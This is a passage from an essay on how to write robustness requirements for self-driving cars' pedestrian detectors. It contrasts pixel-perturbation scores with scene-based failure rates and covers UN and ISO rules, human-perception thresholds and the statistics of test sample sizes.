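2. The metric in the requirement must track that hazard, so that a detector with a better score fails less often when the hazard arises.
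3. Pixel-norm scores do not reliably track failures under scene changes.
4. A requirement about weather, light or pose therefore should not rest on a pixel-norm score.

### Hazards nobody has listed

Premise 1 can be questioned because nobody can list every hazard in advance. A pixel attack doesn't require such a list, so a developer might hope that it measures how easily a detector fails in general, including in scenes nobody anticipated.

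A general score has no natural pass mark, because no calculation converts a detector's mAP under attack into the number of pedestrians a car will miss. A pass mark can be set for a named hazard, such as a pedestrian, because the car must detect the pedestrian from farther away than its stopping distance.

Lists of hazards can also be long and systematic. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways a computer vision system can go wrong, sorted by where the trouble starts, such as the light source, the air, the object or the camera. (This is a different team from the one that certified camera movements.) They kept the 954 entries that concern changes to a single image. Any such list will miss something. A search over scene parameters can find failures that no list contains, whereas PGD only produces images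 close to the original.

### A cheap and repeatable score

The best objection to premise 2 is that pixel-perturbation tests are easier to run and reproduce than scene tests. Twenty steps of PGD take about twenty forward and backward passes per image and require no new photographs. Two laboratories that run the same attack on the same model get nearly the same score, and a certificate even covers images that nobody has tested. Scene metrics depend on the ranges and weights the tester chooses, and in the invented grid of sun and fog, changing the weights reversed the ranking of two detectors.

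A scene test becomes as repeatable as a pixel test once the tester publishes the list of scenes and how they were sampled. Others can then dispute those choices, which is an advantage, since pixel scores also depend on choices, such as which attack to use. One family of detectors looked fairly strong under generic attacks at 8/255, but an attack on attention weights at the same perturbation limit reduced one member's score almost to zero.

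An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers so little fog that few drivers would notice it. Certificates over scene parameters cover larger changes, but so far only in narrow simulated cases. PGD is still useful during development because it takes little compute, so a developer can run it every night to catch a software update that has made the detector more fragile. However, the PGD score doesn't measure how often the detector misses pedestrians.

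### Where the two kinds of robustness agree

The main objection to premise 3 is that models robust to pixel perturbations are sometimes also robust to scene changes. Mild adversarial training made CIFAR-10 classifiers perform better on corrupted images, and five camera-only detectors ranked in the same order at night as under lasting patches.

Pixel hardening could help or hurt at dusk. A camera raises its sensitivity in low light, which makes images noisier, and hardening helped classifiers most against noise. But dusk also lowers contrast, and hardening made classifiers worse at low contrast. Which effect is larger depends on the camera and the street lighting, and a pixel score measures neither. A tester who cares about noise can add it to the dusk scenes at the level the camera produces.

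Comparisons of ImageNet classifiers also gave little support for a general link between the two kinds of robustness. Anyone who substitutes one measurement for another has to show that the substitute works for the detectors in question, so the lack of a decisive study counts against citing the pixel score. If such a study found that pixel scores predict failure rates well, including among detectors trained to score highly, premise 3 would be false and the conclusion would no longer follow.

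### Failures that exist only in a simulator

The conclusion could be wrong even if all three premises are true, because scene tests might be a worse basis for a requirement than pixel-perturbation tests. Most scene tests use simulators, where a detector can fail in ways it would not on a real road. For example, it might miss a simulated pedestrian only because the rendered coat looks like plastic.

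A false failure of this kind wastes engineering time, but a team can check it, as Hamdi and colleagues did with photographs of a toy car. A false pass is more dangerous. CARLA's images lack motion blur, so a detector could find a pedestrian in simulation and miss one on the road. Confirming the simulator's failures on a test track won't reveal its false passes, so the team also has to stage some scenes that the detector passed.

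Under the draft of the new UN rules on automated driving, manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limitations, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Pixel scores also have a limitation, because the images that PGD constructs hardly ever occur on the road.

### Matching the metric to the hazard

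The argument so far concerns weather, light and pose, but attacks on a car call for different metrics. Fog occurs regardless of when a detector is weakest, so the share of scenes that fail, weighted by how often they occur, is a fair measure of the risk. An attacker chooses a condition that makes the detector fail, so an average over conditions understates the risk.

Some attackers alter the digital image after the camera has taken it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight ways to attack a vehicle's vision system, including the man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder intercepts data in transit and changes it. Pixel-norm robustness is a suitable metric for this hazard because the intruder can change every pixel, as PGD assumes.

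Even against an intruder who can write to the image stream, robustness to small pixel perturbations is a second line of defence. Such an intruder can replace the whole picture, and nobody in the car is watching the stream. The intruder has to keep changes within 8/255 only if they must also get past some automatic check. The requirement should first be that the car verifies where its camera data come from. It can then cite accuracy under several strong attacks, stating the norm, ε, the losses and the number of rounds.

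Other attackers alter the objects in front of the camera and need no access to the car at all. Gupta and Passerone describe these examples, among others:

- A round mirror threw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h.
- A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3.
- Posters on the road surface made three-dimensional detectors report obstacles that weren't there.
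- Retroreflective patches on traffic signs did nothing by day but caused misreadings at night, when a car's headlights lit them up.

Most of these changes are large and cover a small area, so a limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't describe them. In the *PBCAT* experiments, ordinary ℓ∞ training also protected a detector against patches far less well than training designed for patches did.

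To make a pattern p work from a moving car, an attacker can use a method called Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the pattern over many viewing conditions at once:

maximise over p: E_t [ L(f(t(x, p)), y) ]

Here t is a randomly drawn viewing condition, t(x, p) is the picture of scene x with pattern p in place under that condition, and L is the detector's loss for the correct answer y. One attack of this kind made a detector consistently report altered stop signs as other objects. The matching test measures how often the most damaging pattern found makes the detector miss an object or report a false obstacle, over stated distances, angles and lighting. The lighting has to include darkness and headlights, because a daytime test would not reveal the effect of the retroreflective patches.

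| Hazard | Metric to cite | Use of a pixel-norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog, dusk, unusual poses | Failure rate over a stated distribution, plus the worst failures a search finds | Quick check during development |
| Intruder alters the digital image | Accuracy under several strong attacks at a stated norm and ε, or a certified radius | Main metric, once the car verifies its camera data |
| Attacker alters a sign, vehicle or road surface | Attack success rate over stated distances, angles and lighting | Little |

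Natural conditions and attacks can produce identical images. For example, a shadow across a speed-limit sign may come from a branch or from a board that someone is holding up. The tester needs the failure rate for shadows from branches and the worst case for shadows from boards.

### How much change people tolerate

A weather requirement must state how bad conditions may get before a missed detection is excusable. Hu and colleagues propose basing that limit on human decisions. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's. They turned this principle into a four-step test.

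1. Measure how much an alteration degrades an image for a human viewer. Their measure, Δv, is 1 minus a standard estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 0 for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture, and close to 1 when little information is left. They avoided mean squared error, a close relative of the ℓ2 norm, because it doesn't reflect the change that people perceive.
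2. Show people original and altered images for a fifth of a second each, and ask whether there is a car. About 2,000 online participants did this for eight filters, with 1,000 pairs of images for each filter.
3. Find the value of Δv at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. This is the limit.
4. Test the model on images altered up to the limit, and require accuracy no lower than on the originals.

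Hu and colleagues found these limits for four filters that they tested on both ImageNet photographs and the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Limit on Δv, ImageNet | Limit on Δv, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerated far more degradation in the larger photographs, so a carmaker can't apply a limit measured on one kind of image to another. It would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera and task. This would need little viewing time, since the 5,000 answers for one filter took 1,000 seconds in all.

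For driving, the method's limit may be too lenient on the model. It is based on what people can see in a fifth-of-a-second glance, but a driver watches a moving scene for seconds and may see through more fog. Δv suits changes such as blur, noise and contrast, but doesn't cover changes in pose or viewpoint.

The rule also compares a model only with itself. In the paper's illustration, a classifier meets the requirement even though it gets only one of three original images and a third of the altered ones right. A driving requirement would also need to set a minimum accuracy.

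The pass rule is too strict in another respect. Under Gaussian noise, the classifier ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 points of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.61. It failed because the data could not rule out a loss, which might have been as large as 1.5 points. A model with no true loss would fail 95% of the time. If the rule required ruling out only losses above 2 points, that model would pass about 95% of the time with the same standard error.

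### What the standards and regulations ask for

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the newest texts, two versions of its rules on automated driving systems with a shared technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, while the global technical regulation is a template that each country may turn into its own law. Both apply only to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, such as those that let the driver look away on a motorway, so they don't cover automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car.

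Regulation No. 185 is not in force as of October 2026. Under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that it would take effect in roughly a month.

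Neither version sets a robustness metric. Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley found general duties in the draft, such as detecting and responding to relevant objects, but no quantitative performance requirements. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page that tracks the proposal, a co-chair explained that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale.

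The manufacturer therefore chooses the metric, and an official has to judge that choice. Nothing in these accounts of the rules would stop a manufacturer from citing accuracy at ε = 8/255 as evidence about fog. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which gives an assessor grounds to ask for fog and dusk scenes instead. The comparison with a human driver is also left open. Under a proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this comparison, and no single approach would be presumed better. Thresholds like those of Hu and colleagues could be one such approach. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that regulators foresee at least two rounds of amendments, so a metric could still be added to the rules.

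The industry standards divide hazards much as the table above does. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, search for unknown ones and set their own acceptance criteria. It does not cover cyberattacks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for the parts of a car that use machine learning. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold for a detector.

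ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes how to analyse threats from attackers and manage cybersecurity risks, and UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of vehicle approval. Both address the manufacturer's process, and neither sets a perturbation limit ε or a minimum accuracy under attack. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new automated driving rules as consistent with the principles of Regulation No. 155.

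ISO/IEC 24029 comes closest to pixel-norm robustness. Its first part (2021) surveys methods for assessing neural network robustness, and its second (2023) covers formal methods, which include exact certificates. The standard applies to all kinds of neural networks, and users choose the range of changes and the pass mark.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions adversarial examples. But Article 15 applies only indirectly to a car's pedestrian detector, because the Act, as passed in 2024, exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its provisions. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

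Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, introduced new protocols in 2026. It tests whole cars on a track, including some pedestrian runs in darkness. The result depends on whether the car avoids the target or how much it slows, which is much closer to the hazard than any image score. But a track programme can't establish a failure rate precisely, since even 30 runs without a collision would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

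### A requirement for pedestrians at dusk

A weak requirement might read, "The pedestrian detector shall be robust to image perturbations of ε = 8/255 and shall perform reliably at dusk." It doesn't specify the norm, the attack or the score, and it sets no pass mark for "reliably". A detector could meet the first half and still miss every pedestrian at dusk. A better requirement would fill in the entries below, where the values are illustrative.

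- **Hazard:** the car hits a pedestrian at dusk because the detector finds the person too late or loses track of them.
- **Ranges:** sun between the horizon and 6° below it, any direction of travel, street lamps on or off, road dry or wet, visibility of at least 200 m, speed up to 30 miles per hour. Pedestrians are 1 to 2 m tall, in dark or light clothing, standing or walking, and up to half hidden.
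- **Distribution:** the test team draws 3,000 scenes at random, weighted by records of where and when cars meet pedestrians at dusk. It adds scenes until each of the four combinations of road surface and street lighting has at least 300.
- **Pass criterion:** the detector finds the pedestrian before the car reaches its stopping distance, 26 m on a dry road and 51 m on a wet one, and never loses them for more than a tenth of a second. It does this in all 3,000 scenes and in every added one.
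- **Worst case:** a search with a stated number of tries looks for failures within the same ranges. The developer fixes each one or removes the condition from the operational design domain.
- **Evidence:** the detector's version, the full list of scenes, and a comparison of simulated with real results.

The stopping distances come from the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used for a human driver with a one-second reaction time. In some scenes, people looking at the camera image won't find the pedestrian at 51 m either. The team should keep those scenes, because a careful driver who can't see far enough slows down. A failure in those scenes is a reason to lower the permitted speed on wet roads at dusk.

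The separate results for each combination matter because an average can hide conditions where a system performs poorly. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. Changing from day to night reduced performance by about 31%, as did changing from country to town, while moderate rain reduced it by about 7%. The effects of combined changes weren't additive. Some partly offset each other, while a change of season together with a change between day and night was especially harmful. The percentages don't transfer to a pedestrian detector, because these networks don't report objects, but a single score would have hidden the differences between conditions.

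### How many scenes are enough

If a detector fails in a share p of scenes, the probability that it passes n independent scenes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the bound is just under 0.1%. A detector that fails in 0.1% of scenes would have only a 5% chance of passing.

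A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good detectors. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would fail the test 45% of the time. Allowing a few failures in a larger test keeps the same bound and rejects fewer good detectors.

| Failures allowed | Scenes needed for a 0.1% bound | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
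| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93% |

The formula assumes independent samples, and video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of driving. Suppose a team records 30 frames from each of 100 approaches to a pedestrian, and the correlation between results within one approach is 0.9. The effective number of scenes is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 111, so a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the failure rate. The drafted requirement therefore counts each approach as one scene.

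Repeated testing weakens the bound too. If a developer tries 14 versions of a detector, each with a true failure rate of 0.1% and each on a fresh set of 3,000 scenes, there is about an even chance that at least one passes by luck. Reusing the same scenes is worse, because the developer can fix the detector's failures on those scenes alone. The tester should keep the scenes secret, draw new ones for each attempt and record the number of attempts.

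A failure rate of 0.1% would also be far too high as a safety target for a whole fleet. If 100,000 cars each met one pedestrian at dusk every day, the detector would fail in 100 of those encounters a day. Other sensors and later camera frames would catch some of these failures, so 0.1% might be acceptable for one component of the car. Showing a rate below one in a million by the same method would take three million scenes without a failure.

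The bound also covers only the population from which the team drew its scenes. Let s be the share of simulated scenes that fail, a the share of those that also fail in reality, and b the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. The real failure rate is then

s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a detector fails on 30 of 3,000 simulated scenes, and 18 of those 30 failures recur on a test track. The team also stages 300 randomly chosen scenes that the detector passed in simulation, and it passes them all again, so b, the real failure rate among scenes passed in simulation, is below 1%. The overall real failure rate is then between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty in b. Even if the detector had passed all 3,000 simulated scenes, the 300 staged scenes would show only that the real failure rate is below 1%, a bound ten times the simulator's 0.1%.

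To claim 0.1% for the road, the team needs about 3,000 real encounters. It can collect them from recorded video instead of staging them, because a detector can run on recordings. Twenty test cars that each pass ten pedestrians an evening would record that many in 15 evenings. Consecutive evenings would all fall in one season and perhaps one city, so the team would have to spread the recording over the places and months in which the car will drive.
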